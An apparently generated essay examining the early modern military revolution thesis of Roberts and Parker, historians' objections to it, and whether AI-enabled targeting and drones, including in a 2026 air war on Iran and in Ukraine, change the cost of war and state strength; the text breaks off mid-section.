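# The early modern military revolution thesis as an analogy for AI

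## What Roberts and Parker argued

The military revolution thesis is the claim that changes in early modern warfare drove the growth of the European state. Michael Roberts, a historian of Sweden, proposed it in his inaugural lecture at Queen's University Belfast in January 1955. Geoffrey Parker criticised and reworked it in a 1976 article and a 1988 book, *The Military Revolution*. Both argued that new weapons and new ways of using them made war so large and expensive that rulers had to find new taxes, lenders and officials to keep fighting.

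People who write about AI cite this history because it is the best-known case in which a change in weapons seems to have changed who could rule and how. If muskets and cannon helped produce the modern state, then AI might strengthen that state or remove some of the reasons for it. Whether this inference holds depends on the steps in between.

A fifteenth-century ruler usually raised an army for a campaign and sent it home afterwards. By 1700 a great power kept its regiments in peacetime, clothed them, counted them and borrowed against future taxes to pay them. Parker (1976), in *The "Military Revolution," 1560-1660*, estimated that the French crown had about 40,000 soldiers in the 1470s, 80,000 in the 1590s and 400,000 in the 1700s. He found that the armies of the major European states grew roughly tenfold between 1530 and 1710. Some states could not sustain this growth. Spain's forces grew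 from 20,000 in the 1470s to 300,000 in the 1630s, then fell to 50,000 by the 1700s, though the last figure excludes Spain's other European territories.

### From drill to the state: Roberts

Roberts began with battlefield tactics. On his account, sixteenth-century infantry fought in enormous squares of men with pikes (long thrusting spears), and firearms played a supporting part. A single musketeer was not much use because his weapon was inaccurate and slow to fire. *Was there a Military Revolution in Sixteenth- and Seventeenth-Century Europe?*, a University of Oregon teaching page, gives an expert's rate of fire as one shot every two minutes.

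In December 1594 Count William Louis of Nassau wrote to his cousin Maurice, who commanded the army of the Dutch Republic, describing how musketeers could keep up a steady fire. He had worked out the method from an ancient treatise on Greek drill. Parker (2022), in *Is The Military Revolution Dead Yet?*, translates the letter. The musketeers stand in ranks, and the first rank fires together and marches to the back to reload. The second rank then fires and follows, and by the time the last rank has fired, the first is ready again. If each man needs two minutes between shots, ten ranks can fire a volley every twelve seconds.

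The manoeuvre fails if the men behind panic when the front rank turns its back on the enemy, and only practice prevents this. In August 1595 the two cousins drilled about 2,500 foot soldiers together, and one observer noted that the army drilled daily from then on. The Dutch also made their units smaller and added officers. A 1607 drill book divided musket handling into forty-two numbered positions, with a picture for each.

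Roberts argued that drill led to standing armies. A government that dismissed its soldiers at the end of a campaign would waste the money it had spent training them, so it kept them on.

King Gustavus Adolphus of Sweden took Maurice's reforms further in the 1620s and early 1630s. Echevarria and Shaw (1992), in *The New Military Revolution*, quote Roberts's view that Maurice's changes were "a revolution that stopped half-way", and they list closer coordination between pikes and muskets, the massed salvo and lighter field guns among what Gustavus added. His cavalry charged home with sabres, where others had trotted up, fired and trotted back. A commander who could rely on his infantry to stand could seek battle. He could also run several armies at once on a single plan, as Gustavus did in Germany. This took more men, which led to what Roberts called a "prodigious increase in the scale of warfare".

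Summaries of Roberts's lecture disagree about whether he thought new strategy led to bigger armies or the reverse. In 1976 Parker wrote that Roberts saw the bigger armies as a result of the new strategy, and Echevarria and Shaw read Roberts the same way. In Parker's 2022 summary, the armies grew first, and their growth forced the new strategy on commanders. In both versions the original cause is tactical.

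The last step is political. Big permanent armies needed more money, food, cloth and recruits than the old arrangements could supply. Rulers had bought much of this from military contractors, private suppliers of troops, ships, arms or credit, who charged heavily. In Roberts's account, the state handled far more of this business itself by the end of the period. Black, in *Was there a Military Revolution in Early Modern Europe?*, summarises the argument as saying that the new way of fighting made the modern state both possible and necessary. The state was necessary because someone had to pay the army, and possible, presumably, because a ruler with a permanent army could make his subjects pay.

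### Nördlingen and the artillery fortress: Parker

Textbooks adopted the argument of Roberts's lecture, and for twenty years hardly anyone tested it. Parker then asked why, if Swedish tactics were so superior, the Swedes lost so badly at Nördlingen.

Parrott describes the battle of Nördlingen, in southern Germany, in *The Military Revolution in Early Europe*. In September 1634 the Swedes and their German Protestant allies attacked a Spanish and Imperial army outside the town, wore themselves out in failed assaults and broke when the other side counter-attacked. They lost some 6,000 dead, fifty-four cannon and all their baggage. The Spanish infantry fought in tercios, the kind of regiment Roberts had used as his example of the old, clumsy way of fighting.

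One battle is weak evidence, especially since the Swedish side was outnumbered and attacking, and Imperial troops shared in the victory. But Parker also showed that Spanish infantry already served in companies of 120 to 150 men by the 1560s, that the duke of Alva had put musketeers into every company in the 1550s, and that recruits spent a year or two in garrisons in Italy or North Africa before they went to the front. Parrott (1985), in *Strategy and Tactics in the Thirty Years' War*, takes this to show that the Spanish were as progressive as their rivals in firepower, small units and training.

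The dates were an even stronger objection, because Dutch drill cannot have caused growth in armies that came before it. Emperor Charles V had 55,000 men at the siege of Metz in 1552, before Maurice was born. Spain's army in the Low Countries numbered 86,000 in 1574, when Maurice was six.

Parker accepted that armies had grown but attributed the growth to siege warfare. Medieval castles had high, thin walls that could withstand ladders and catapults. In the 1430s and 1440s French royal artillery began to bring such walls down, and for some decades attackers had the advantage. Murray, in *Thoughts on RMAs and the Rise of the West*, explains that castles that would once have held out for months now surrendered in days, and that the French used this to drive the English from France. In the 1480s Ferdinand and Isabella brought almost 180 siege guns against the Moorish strongholds of Granada.

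Italian engineers countered cannon with the artillery fortress, a low, thick-walled fort with angled bastions that let defenders cover its walls with fire. Most scholars call it the *trace italienne*. Parker popularised that name but has since withdrawn it, because he could find nobody in the early modern period who used it. In a search of digitised books, the name first appeared in 1972, the year he used it in a book of his own.

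The design uses a low wall backed with packed earth, which absorbs shot that would shatter bare stone, and a ditch in front that hides much of the wall from the besiegers' guns. But a low wall is easier to climb, and the men behind its thick parapet cannot see the ground at the foot of the wall. Round or square towers only partly help, because each has a patch of dead ground in front of it where attackers can shelter and dig. The bastion, a four-sided platform that juts out from the wall and ends in a point, removes this dead ground. Its two long faces point toward the enemy, and the two short flanks that join them to the wall hold guns that fire along the wall and across the face of the next bastion. Engineers spaced the bastions within gunshot of each other, so anyone who reached the foot of the wall came under fire from the side. Murray dates the first fortress of this type to 1515, at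 the papal port of Civitavecchia.

Bombardment followed by assault no longer worked against such a place. The attacker had to surround the town and starve it, which meant digging a ring of siege works beyond the range of its guns, holding the ring for months and keeping off any army that came to the rescue. At 's-Hertogenbosch in 1629, the ring was 40 kilometres long and the besiegers numbered 25,000, according to the University of Oregon. Murray puts besieging armies at up to 40,000, not counting the troops needed to block a relief force. Defenders needed men too, because every stretch of fortification required a garrison, and the Low Countries built some 43 kilometres of modern defences between 1529 and 1572.

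The Oregon page puts Gustavus's forces at 183,000 men in 1631, while Parker counts about 120,000 at the king's death in 1632. The main field army had only about 20,000 men, and most of the rest were holding towns or trying to take them.

Parker also checked his argument by comparing regions. Armies kept fighting frequent battles in central France, the British Isles and much of Germany, which had few artillery fortresses, while war became a series of sieges in Lombardy and the Low Countries, which had many. Maurice avoided battle in the Low Countries because he understood the terrain.

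Fortresses explain why rulers wanted more men, and the pike helps to explain how they could get them. Few men could afford a warhorse and full armour, but a pikeman's equipment cost little more than a week of his wages. Armies grew in the 1530s and then stopped growing for about four decades, because no government could mobilise, pay and feed a larger force. Further growth required better administration and, above all, better credit. Spain borrowed against its revenues up to ten years ahead and still left troops unpaid for months or years, so mutiny became almost routine. The Dutch paid interest and repaid loans on time, and in an emergency they could borrow a million florins in two days at 3 percent. They fought Spain from 1621 to 1648 without a single mutiny, although the war's average annual cost rose from 13 million florins in the 1620s to 19 million in the 1640s. England copied Dutch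 methods after 1689 and could then keep an army of 90,000 fighting overseas for years.

Parker's 1988 book uses the Republic of Siena as an example of a state that adopted the new defences without enough money to support them. In 1553 Siena, under threat from Florence and Emperor Charles V, began building an ambitious set of modern fortifications, but labour, money and materials all ran short. The works were still unfinished when the enemy invaded in 1554, and the republic had spent so much on them that it could neither raise a relief army nor hire and man a fleet to help its coastal forts. Siena surrendered in 1555, and Florence later annexed it. The Sienese understood the new technology well and had adopted it, but they could not pay for both the walls and an army outside them. A small republic facing a duke and an emperor might well have lost anyway, so Siena's defeat illustrates the mechanism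 but is weak evidence for it.

### The four links

Roberts and Parker share one chain of reasoning. It breaks into four links, and they differ over each.

1. New weapons and tactics change what wins wars. Roberts had in mind drilled infantry firing in lines, from the 1590s to the 1630s. Parker had in mind cannon and then the artillery fortress, which was in place by the 1520s. He has since given volley fire a larger role, as the last of four developments that came together at the battle of Lützen in 1632.

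2. Winning then takes larger, permanent and costlier forces. For Roberts, forces became permanent because training was expensive, and large because strategy grew more ambitious. Parker traced their size to sieges and garrisons. He thought permanence was nothing new, since several Italian states had kept standing armies in the fifteenth century.

3. Rulers build taxes, credit and administration to pay for them. In Roberts's version the causation runs mainly from the army to the state. In Parker's it runs both ways, since armies could not grow until there were officials and lenders to support them. His 1976 article even lists government and finance among factors "totally unrelated to the art of war itself". That is a large concession, because it makes the state partly a cause of the military growth that is supposed to explain it.

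4. Rulers who do so prevail over rivals at home and abroad. Roberts dwelt on the ruler's growing authority at home. Parker agreed about that, and his 1988 book gave more room to rivals abroad, including the peoples whom Europeans conquered overseas. The Hoover Institution offers a blunt version, in which only a few monarchs could afford the new forces and powerful neighbours swallowed the rest.

Historians have since disputed all of this, and in particular whether armies made states or states made armies.

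The chain is meant to produce what John Brewer called a "fiscal-military state", one that organises its taxes, borrowing and administration mainly to sustain war. Brewer introduced the term in *The Sinews of Power* (1989), a study of Britain between 1688 and 1783. His example shows that such a state did not have to be an absolute monarchy, because in Britain Parliament voted the taxes and backed the debt. Bäckström (2023), in *Military Revolution and the Thirty Years War 1618–1648*, notes that the historian Jan Glete treats the fiscal-military state as a complex organisation that lowered the transaction costs of war, roughly the trouble and expense of finding suppliers, bargaining with them and enforcing the agreements.

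### Military revolutions and revolutions in military affairs

Other writers have borrowed Roberts's phrase for different things. MacGregor Knox and Williamson Murray, in a book they edited in 2001, use "military revolution" for any change in warfare that also remakes state and society. John F. Morris, a US Army officer and historian writing for the Modern War Institute, gives their list of five:

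1. the seventeenth-century creation of the modern state and modern military institutions
2. the French Revolution
3. the Industrial Revolution
4. the First World War, which combined the first three
5. nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles

Roberts and Parker's subject is roughly the first item, the upheaval that created the state. Knox and Murray use a separate term, revolution in military affairs (RMA), for a smaller cluster of changes in technology, tactics or organisation confined to the military. In his later paper, Murray counts gunpowder artillery as the first RMA and the artillery fortress as the second, and places both within that much longer upheaval.

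Writers on AI often conflate the three ideas. If AI brings an RMA, armies will fight differently, but that alone doesn't imply any change in taxes or constitutions. If it brings a military revolution in the wider sense, society changes too, by whatever route. Someone who invokes Roberts and Parker is claiming that society changes through the cost of forces and the means of paying for them, and needs evidence for each link.

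Writers confused "military revolution" with "revolution in military affairs" before the debate about AI. Bobbitt, in *The Shield of Achilles*, writes that a "revolution in military affairs" brought forth the modern state, which Knox and Murray would call a military revolution. The National Interest's *Cavalry to Computer* uses "military revolution" for the weapons and methods that won the Gulf War of 1991. Echevarria and Shaw did go back to Roberts, and judged the same war under his headings of tactics, strategy, army size and social effect. They concluded that the new armies would be more expensive and more skilled, but that size would matter less. If they were right, the cost and size of armies no longer rose together, as they had in early modern Europe.

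Murray later revised his 2001 list of military revolutions. In the later version, the fifth revolution is a combination of science, information technology and communications that began towards the end of the Second World War and is still under way. AI could be a new phase of that revolution, whereas on the 2001 list it would have to be a sixth revolution or only an RMA. Morris includes fully automated weapons among the present changes in warfare, but leaves open whether those changes amount to another RMA, a military revolution or something larger than either.

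## What historians dispute

Few historians now accept the whole military revolution thesis, and several have declared it dead. Parker collected these declarations in his 2022 essay, the latest of them from 2019, and then explained how he planned to revise the argument. The critics disagree with one another, and their objections do not depend on each other. Some think weapons changed too slowly to transform anything, while others accept that war changed but think strong states came first.

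### Weapons and dates

Roberts placed his revolution between 1560 and 1660. David Eltis, in a 1995 book on the sixteenth century, argued that this is too late, because armies had already adopted gunpowder weapons and worked out a doctrine for them in the early 1500s. Jeremy Black thinks it is too early. He regards Roberts's century as a time of limited change between two more important periods, and puts the decisive growth after 1660. (Accounts of Black differ on when his revolution ended. Some give 1710, while Bäckström gives 1760.)

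Clifford Rogers, a historian of medieval warfare, argued that there were five military revolutions instead of one. In his account, infantry changed in the fourteenth century, artillery in the fifteenth, fortifications in the sixteenth and firearms between 1580 and 1630, and armies grew between 1650 and 1715.

One objection to the thesis is that a change that takes four centuries is too slow to be called a revolution. Rogers answered this by borrowing "punctuated equilibrium" from biology, Stephen Jay Gould's argument that species stay much the same for long periods and then change in short bursts. Parker has adopted the idea, and he spots the bursts with a test taken from Knox and Murray, which imagines moving an officer forward in time and asks whether he would understand what he saw. Parker thinks a commander from the battle of St Quentin, in the mid-sixteenth century, could have followed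 the early campaigns of the Thirty Years' War but would have struggled to understand Lützen in 1632. He thinks the commanders at Lützen could have made sense of the Western Front in 1914.

This is a reasonable defence of the word "revolution", but nobody can run the test, so the result depends on Parker's judgement about hypothetical officers. The test also concerns only how armies fight. A battle that passes it is evidence of an RMA, but the political part of the thesis needs separate evidence.

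Parrott and Ágoston (2025) set a stricter standard in *Introduction to volume III* of the Cambridge History of War. They would call a weapon revolutionary only if it immediately made earlier weapons or tactics obsolete, as the machine gun did, and they find no such gun between 1450 and 1850. The musket improved in small steps. After the 1680s, for instance, the flintlock let infantry fire faster and stand closer together because they no longer had to handle burning match cord. Cannon became lighter and more numerous but remained smooth-bore muzzle-loaders throughout.

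Kelly DeVries, a historian of medieval military technology, doubted from the start that Parker had shown what guns changed. Reviewing the 1988 book with Bert Hall, he complained that it lacked a real comparative perspective, and the two suggested that the thesis might not last. Later comparisons have tended to support the complaint. Ming generals copied European firearms, tested them, and concluded that mounted archers still worked best against nomad cavalry. Superior numbers and good supplies greatly helped the Ottomans capture Constantinople in 1453, with 70,000 besiegers facing 10,000 defenders, though popular histories credit giant cannon.

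The thesis fits naval warfare better than land warfare. Until the mid-seventeenth century, fleets consisted largely of merchant ships with extra cannon. During the Anglo-Dutch wars of the 1650s and 1660s, navies began to fight in a single line, with each ship firing its whole broadside. Converted merchant ships could not survive in that line, so governments needed purpose-built ships with up to 80 or 100 guns, and dockyards to maintain them. States that could not pay for this fell permanently behind. Parrott and Ágoston call this change perhaps the nearest thing to a genuine military revolution in the period. It supports Parker, who had added navies to the argument, more than it supports Roberts.

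### The size of armies

Historians count early modern soldiers from musters, pay lists and orders of battle, all of which are misleading. Pay lists include invented men whose wages officers pocketed. Orders of battle list the units but not the number of men in each.

The table below gives widely circulated figures for the total forces of four states. Many such figures go back to Parker's 1976 article, and others to Jan Glete and reference works. The last column is a check from Gennaioli and Voth's *State Capacity and Military Conflict* (2015), which takes its land-army figures from the economic historians Karaman and Pamuk.

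| State | c. 1630 | c. 1650 | c. 1710 | 1700, in Gennaioli and Voth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 200,000 | 100,000 | 340,000–380,000 | 224,000 |
| Sweden | 45,000 | 70,000 | 100,000 | no figure |
| Dutch Republic | 70,000 | 30,000 | 120,000 | 90,000 |
| Spain | 300,000 | 100,000 | 50,000 | 37,000 |

If the figures are taken at face value, the four states together had about 615,000 soldiers around 1630 and between 610,000 and 650,000 around 1710. On these numbers, the total barely grew in eighty years, and the main change was that France replaced Spain as the largest military power.

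But the figures for 1630 are the weakest in the table. Spain's 300,000 matches a boast by King Philip IV, who told the Council of Castile in 1626 that he had nearly that many infantry and cavalry in his pay the year before, plus 500,000 militia. For France, David Parrott studied the army's finance, recruitment and deployment between 1624 and 1642. A review for History in Focus judges that he proved French forces "far smaller than is usually suggested".

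Parrott and Ágoston now extend this finding to the rest of Europe. They put the typical strength of a major state's forces at 50,000 to 60,000 from the mid-sixteenth to the mid-seventeenth century, with France and Spain perhaps reaching 70,000 to 80,000. Armies did reach 100,000 in the Thirty Years' War, but only very briefly. If France and Spain each had 80,000 men in 1630, the total for the four states drops to 275,000 and then more than doubles by 1710.

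So whether armies grew in Roberts's century or in Black's depends heavily on two doubtful numbers. Parrott and Ágoston's case for France looks strong. Their ceiling for Spain is harder to accept, because it is lower than Parker's count for the Low Countries army alone in 1574, and Gennaioli and Voth give Spain 145,000 soldiers in 1550. Estimates for France around 1700 range from 224,000 to Parker's 400,000, but even the lowest exceeds the table's 200,000 for 1630, so there is little doubt that the French army grew between those dates.

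If French armies stayed about the same size for a century after the artillery fortress appeared, fortresses alone did not make them grow, which is a problem for Parker's account. Parker replies that rulers could not yet pay for the men they wanted, which is fair but makes money the limiting factor. Towns also had cheaper options than the thesis suggests, and many patched up their medieval walls instead of rebuilding. Besiegers often preferred a surprise attack or a mine under the wall to a long blockade. The proportion of cavalry rose in the later part of the Thirty Years' War, the opposite of what one would expect if sieges had come to dominate.

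The difficulty of feeding troops, which had little to do with weapons, also limited the size of field armies. Most lived off the country they marched through, and even 20,000 or 30,000 men ate as much as a fair-sized city. Raimondo Montecuccoli, a seventeenth-century general, thought no commander could manage more than 30,000. At Lützen the two sides together had about 40,000. Field armies grew much larger only in the second half of the century, when governments began to supply them from chains of depots.

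John Lynn, a historian of the French army, attributes the growth of armies more simply to Europe's increased population and wealth. Population does not fit well, because it stalled in the seventeenth century, just before the largest increase in soldiers. The Dutch Republic had about 1.5 million people around 1650 and Spain about 7 million, yet by 1710 the Dutch army was more than twice the size of the Spanish one. Wealth fits better, especially as rulers could spend it on foreign troops, but it had to be wealth that a government could tax or borrow.

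### Whether armies made states

Black's main objection is that the thesis reverses cause and effect. He argues that governments first became better at raising taxes, suppressing opposition and managing their resources, which then made armies of several hundred thousand men possible. The fact that armies grew late supports his argument, as does Parker's admission in 1976 that they could not expand without officials and lenders.

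Still, Gennaioli and Voth report that military costs regularly took 80 percent or more of government spending. Their measure of "tax pressure", revenue per head divided by an urban worker's daily wage, rose in England from 1.5 days' wages in 1500 to 15.5 in 1780. It is hard to imagine a ruler forcing through such an increase without a war to fight. Black may be right that fiscal reform had to come before the giant armies, and Parker may be right that rulers would not have bothered with reform if they had not wanted those armies.

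Spain is a more serious problem for the thesis. I. A. A. Thompson found that the growth of Spain's army in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries contributed to economic collapse and left the central government weaker against regional rebellions. Castile already paid high taxes, and attempts to tax the other regions encouraged them to break away.

To be testable, the thesis must predict which states will adapt. Its defenders can say that Spain lost its position because it failed to adapt. But if they count states that grew stronger as evidence that war builds states, and those that grew weaker as evidence that war weeds out the unfit, no outcome could count against the thesis.

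David Parrott's *The Business of War* (2012) also disputes this link. Between 1560 and 1660, the century in which Roberts saw the state taking over, European rulers handed more of their wars to military contractors than at any other time. A colonel raised a regiment with his own money or loans from bankers, then paid it, appointed its officers and disciplined it. The ruler usually repaid him with the right to collect war taxes from a district, which he did under threat of force. Albrecht von Wallenstein raised entire armies for the Holy Roman Emperor this way, with his regimental officers as subcontractors who put up part of the capital.

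Rulers relied on private financiers because they could raise more money, faster and at lower interest, than a government with a bad record of repayment. They relied on merchants because merchants had suppliers and agents abroad that no royal office could match. After 1660 officers still bought their commissions and often owned their companies or regiments. Parrott and Ágoston find that private supply expanded in the eighteenth century, under closer government supervision.

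Even the monarchies that looked most centralised funded their armies by making concessions. Louis XIV confirmed privileges and gave up direct authority in return for cash. Russia built a vast permanent army from the late seventeenth century, and its rulers secured landowners' cooperation by giving them permanent control over their serfs. Some governments declined to fund military expansion. The Yongle emperor of Ming China spent heavily on foreign campaigns and great fleets in the early fifteenth century, but his officials, who associated good government with light taxes, had the whole programme abandoned within three years of his death.

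This counts against the assumption that European rulers funded their wars by building a bureaucracy, but it doesn't refute the idea that war pushed them to find more money.

### Why some states fell behind

Gennaioli and Voth supply what the thesis lacked, a reason why the same pressure should strengthen one state and weaken another. In their model, two rulers each decide how far to centralise their taxes. Centralising brings in revenue, but the ruler must buy off or fight the local lords who collected it before, and this costs more in a divided country. War may follow, and the winner takes the loser's revenue. If the two sides have equal manpower, ruler H beats ruler F with probability

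p = R_H^λ / (R_H^λ + R_F^λ)

where R is revenue and λ (lambda) measures how much money matters in war. Suppose H has twice F's revenue. He wins about 59 percent of the time if λ is 0.5, 67 percent if it is 1 and 89 percent if it is 3. Gennaioli and Voth treat the military revolution as a rise in λ.

More revenue improves a ruler's chance of winning, but it also makes him a richer prize, and preparing for war uses up money that he could have kept. For two identical countries the model gives

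R = (1/c) × [1 + (θ/4)(λ − 3)]

where c is the cost of centralising and θ (theta) is the probability of war. In a peaceful world θ is zero and each ruler raises 1/c. When λ is below 3, the threat of war lowers revenue, so both rulers build weaker states than they would have built in peace. When it is above 3, the threat raises revenue. This would explain why centuries of medieval fighting produced so few strong states. (Gennaioli and Voth prove that this equilibrium exists only for λ up to 1, and switch to a simpler linear version of the model to study higher values.)

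If one country is more divided than the other, the linear version has a middle range of λ in which the threat of war makes the cohesive country build up its taxes and the divided one hold back. If the divided country is also less effective at fighting, its revenue can fall as money becomes more important. This is a sensible choice for its ruler, because more revenue would be hard to raise at home and his neighbour would probably seize it. The importance of money also changes who is likely to attack. When money hardly matters, a poor ruler has reason to attack a rich one because he has a fair chance of winning a large prize, but when money matters a great deal, the rich ruler is the likely attacker.

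The evidence for the model is thin. Across 374 battles between 1500 and 1800, the richer side won less than half the time before 1650. After 1650 it won more often than its opponent, especially when its revenue advantage was larger. But the regression that estimates the effect of revenue on winning includes only 38 battles from before 1650, compared with 215 from after. The estimated effect rises from 0.45 to 0.62 between the two periods. The early estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero and the later one is significant only at the 10 percent level, so the increase could be due to chance.

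The figures on taxes fit the model too. Before 1650, tax pressure fell from one fifty-year period to the next in none of the cases in the more cohesive states and in 12.5 percent of cases in the more fragmented ones. After 1650, it fell in 12.5 percent of cases in the more cohesive states and 33 percent in the more fragmented ones. Poland, where a single noble could block reform in the assembly, had half of England's revenue in 1500 but only 5 percent of England's in 1780, and its neighbours partitioned it out of existence. These comparisons draw on only 17 states, and Gennaioli and Voth say they are checking correlations, not proving a cause.

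### Whether small states died out

Scott Abramson's *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State* (2016), which covers every European state from 1100 to 1790, finds that small states survived. They should have disappeared if expensive war favoured states with large resources. The average state more than doubled in size between 1400 and 1790, from about 33,000 to 71,000 square kilometres, but a few very large states account for the increase. The median state shrank from about 15,100 square kilometres in 1100 to about 290 in 1790, smaller than modern Malta.

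Small states also lasted longer. Among states that had already survived a century, a large one (at the 75th percentile of size) was about a third less likely to survive the next period than a small one (at the 25th). This pattern did not change significantly during the military revolution. Abramson argues that before the French Revolution a rich town could hire its soldiers. Venice in the fifteenth century had 60 percent more revenue than France. He concludes that the growth of towns caused political fragmentation, based on variations in climate that affected how many people the land could feed.

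Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues (2023) used Abramson's map data in *War Did Make States* but reached a different conclusion. They added data on 346 wars between states and changed the measure, because a simple count of states gives a tiny principality as much weight as France. Their measure, the chance that two points picked at random in Europe belonged to the same state, rose from 0.09 in 1490 to 0.23 in 1790, while the number of states fell only from 263 to 215.

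Cederman and colleagues also separated war from peace. Small states were more likely than large ones to die in wartime, but less likely to in peacetime. Since dynastic unions could end a state without any fighting, counting wartime and peacetime deaths together hides the effect of war. Large states gained much more land in wartime than in peace, although France gained somewhat more peacefully than by war. States that had already conquered a lot tended to conquer more, but this result is weaker. It holds when the researchers compare pairs of states, but disappears when they compare each state only with itself over time.

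Both findings can be true, because Abramson describes the typical state, while Cederman and colleagues describe the state that ruled the typical piece of land. Abramson's regional figures also suggest that the findings are compatible. The number of states kept rising in the belt of rich towns from the Low Countries through the Rhineland to northern Italy. Elsewhere the number began to fall in the early fifteenth century, and the average state grew larger from the early sixteenth.

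Cederman and colleagues have shown that war made big states bigger. Roberts and Parker's thesis depends on the more specific claim that states with better taxes, credit and administration won. A map of borders cannot settle that claim, and for now the battle data come closest to a direct test.

### The Ottoman Empire

The Ottoman Empire is the hardest case for the thesis because it had most elements of the military revolution early. It had artillery, a supply system its enemies admired, and a standing infantry corps, the Janissaries, whom the sultan took as boys from Christian families in the Balkans. According to the figures Gennaioli and Voth use, it had 140,000 soldiers and sailors in 1550, while France had 57,000. If large permanent forces compel a ruler to build a fiscal state, the Ottomans should have built one before almost anyone in Europe. Instead, their tax pressure fell from 1.7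 days' wages in 1500 to 1.5 in 1780.

In a 2013 article, the political scientist Burak Kadercan attributed this to timing. The Ottoman army was already a strong and united institution in the late fourteenth century, while the state was still forming, and this gave it the power to bargain with the sultan and block reforms that threatened its interests. European rulers relied on contractors until well into the seventeenth century, and by the time they created comparable armies, they were better able to control them. If Kadercan is right, a permanent army can prevent the reforms that Roberts thought it would force on a ruler.

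Parrott and Ágoston would be wary of calling this a failure. Most European states relied on local notables and private contractors until about 1750, as the Ottomans did, though historians long took the Ottoman reliance on them as a sign of decline. Outsourcing helped the sultans keep enlarging their armies and gave them flexibility in paying for them. The revenue figures may also understate what Ottoman subjects paid, if local notables collected and spent some of it without sending it to Istanbul. Even so, the low-revenue Ottoman state eventually lost all of Hungary to the Habsburgs after the failed siege of Vienna in 1683.

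### Which links hold up

The evidence for the thesis is strongest after about 1650, when some permanent forces, especially the French army and the big navies, grew far beyond earlier levels, richer states won more of their battles, and divided states with weak finances tended to lose ground. The claim that war drove rulers to raise more money also holds up for much of Europe, though the institutions they built to raise it depended on who already held power and what those people wanted in return. The claim that new weapons led to larger armies is the weakest, at least on land, because the dates do not match and France, the best-studied case, contradicts it. The history is therefore a better guide to how expensive war affects states than to why war becomes expensive.

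## Whether AI changes the cost of war and the strength of states

Writers who apply this history to AI usually start from the weapon, which is where the historical evidence is weakest. Their argument has three premises:

1. AI changes what wins wars.
2. This changes what war costs.
3. The new cost decides which states, companies or armed groups can compete.

The first premise is link 1 of the thesis, and the third resembles link 4. The second is broader than link 2 because it allows for war becoming cheaper as well as more expensive. Link 3, in which rulers develop systems of taxation, credit and administration, is often missing.

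### The air war on Iran

The best recent evidence on the first premise comes from the US and Israeli air campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. US planners used the Maven Smart System, an AI platform that combines video, radar, intercepted signals and older databases to help choose targets. The defence analyst John Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, puts the average in the opening weeks at about 500 targets a day, or just under three minutes for each. The US Air Force hopes to reach 1,000 an hour, or 3.6 seconds each.

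The speed contributed to civilian deaths. On the first day, a strike killed 150 people, 120 of them children, at a school next to a Revolutionary Guard compound. Arquilla attributes the strike to data from before the school opened, which nobody checked against recent satellite images.

Arquilla's *In Iran, air power fails America once again* (2026) argues that the campaign also failed on its own terms. It accepts that AI greatly increased the scale and tempo of the strikes, but argues that a thinking enemy can disperse and disguise what matters most. Iran kept launching missiles and drones, and at one point ChinaTalk's *WarTalk* said 70 percent of its missile force was still intact. Just Security's *Strategic Attack on Iran* called the air campaign tactically impressive, but reported that the Strait of Hormuz stayed closed as the war dragged on. According to Small Wars Journal's summary (2026),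 that article's explanation is that Iran's decentralised leadership adapted quickly to the death of Khamenei, and the United States could then only threaten more of what Iran had already survived.

According to Arquilla, strategic bombing also failed in Korea and Vietnam, long before AI was available. The Iran campaign is evidence that faster targeting does not rescue a strategy that rarely works. It does not show that AI made no difference, because we don't know what the same campaign would have achieved without it.

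Arquilla is much more impressed by the use of AI in Ukraine, where it guides small drones in support of troops. Ukraine has far more drones than trained operators, so one person often steers several towards the battle area and picks targets. AI takes over for the final strike, or when Russian jamming cuts the radio link. Arquilla credits these drones with helping to slow the Russian advance to less than the daily pace of the British on the Somme in 1916. On this evidence, AI is producing at least a revolution in military affairs.

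Breaking Defense (2026) explains the result in Iran by how much each side was willing to endure. Iran was fighting for its existence and could endure the killing of its leaders and the bombing of its airfields. The United States had less at stake, so Iran only had to convince it that winning wasn't worth the effort.

### Cheaper war or more expensive war

The international security scholars Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald argued in 2023 that range, precision and lethality rarely give a state a lasting advantage. In their view, a technology is revolutionary when it reduces the economic or political cost of war, so that a state can keep fighting until it wins. Political costs include casualties, conscription, unpopular taxes and the risk of escalation.

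One example comes from the work of Clifford Rogers. In the mid-thirteenth century, a knight's equipment cost about £32, more than ten years' wages for a foot archer. By the early fifteenth century, a bowman could equip himself well for £1 6s 8d, and a crossbowman could manage with 15s 4d. For the price of one knight's equipment, a ruler could therefore equip 24 bowmen or almost 42 crossbowmen. These ratios are rough because the prices are about 150 years apart and leave out food, wages and the archer's long training.

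None of these men carried a gun, and in *The Military Revolutions of the Hundred Years’ War* Rogers places this "Infantry Revolution" before the gunpowder artillery revolution. The price of a longbow therefore supports a general claim about cost and military power, but it is not evidence for Roberts's or Parker's thesis. Schneider and Macdonald use Parker elsewhere, including his account of Siena, but they rely mainly on Knox and Murray's distinction between military revolutions and RMAs.

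In Schneider and Macdonald's argument, a revolution makes war easier to afford, whereas the military revolution thesis depends on war becoming more expensive. If autonomous weapons did make war cheap, Roberts and Parker's reasoning would imply less pressure for new taxes and officials.

The two accounts can both be true if cheaper soldiers lead rulers to field more of them. A ruler who can equip 24 men for the price of one may equip 100, his neighbour may do the same, and both then have to feed them. For AI, the price of a drone therefore matters less than how many drones a state needs once its enemies have them too.

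Schneider and Macdonald also warn that autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human directing each step, can rarely reduce both kinds of cost at once. A system that protects its crew and lets a commander call off a strike needs good sensors, secure data links and often remote pilots. A Tomahawk missile costs between $1 million and $1.8 million, mainly because of its guidance. Cheap weapons have to act more independently, which makes accidents and unintended escalation more likely. They therefore recommend closely controlled systems for limited conflicts, and large numbers of cheap, expendable ones for a war between great powers.

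The Iran war does not fit the first half of this advice well. American aircraft and missiles kept the attackers' casualties low, but Iran still hurt the attackers politically by closing a shipping route.

### Cannon, firearms and drones

Even if AI changes the cost of war, early modern history does not show who would benefit. Costly cannon favoured central rulers. Mangini and Petroff (2022) argue in *Conflict Technology as a Catalyst of State Formation* that gunpowder made old walls obsolete, and that small polities could not afford new ones. They could form an alliance, but cities in the interior would be tempted to let the border cities pay for the defences. A single territorial state could tax both interior and border cities and build at the border.

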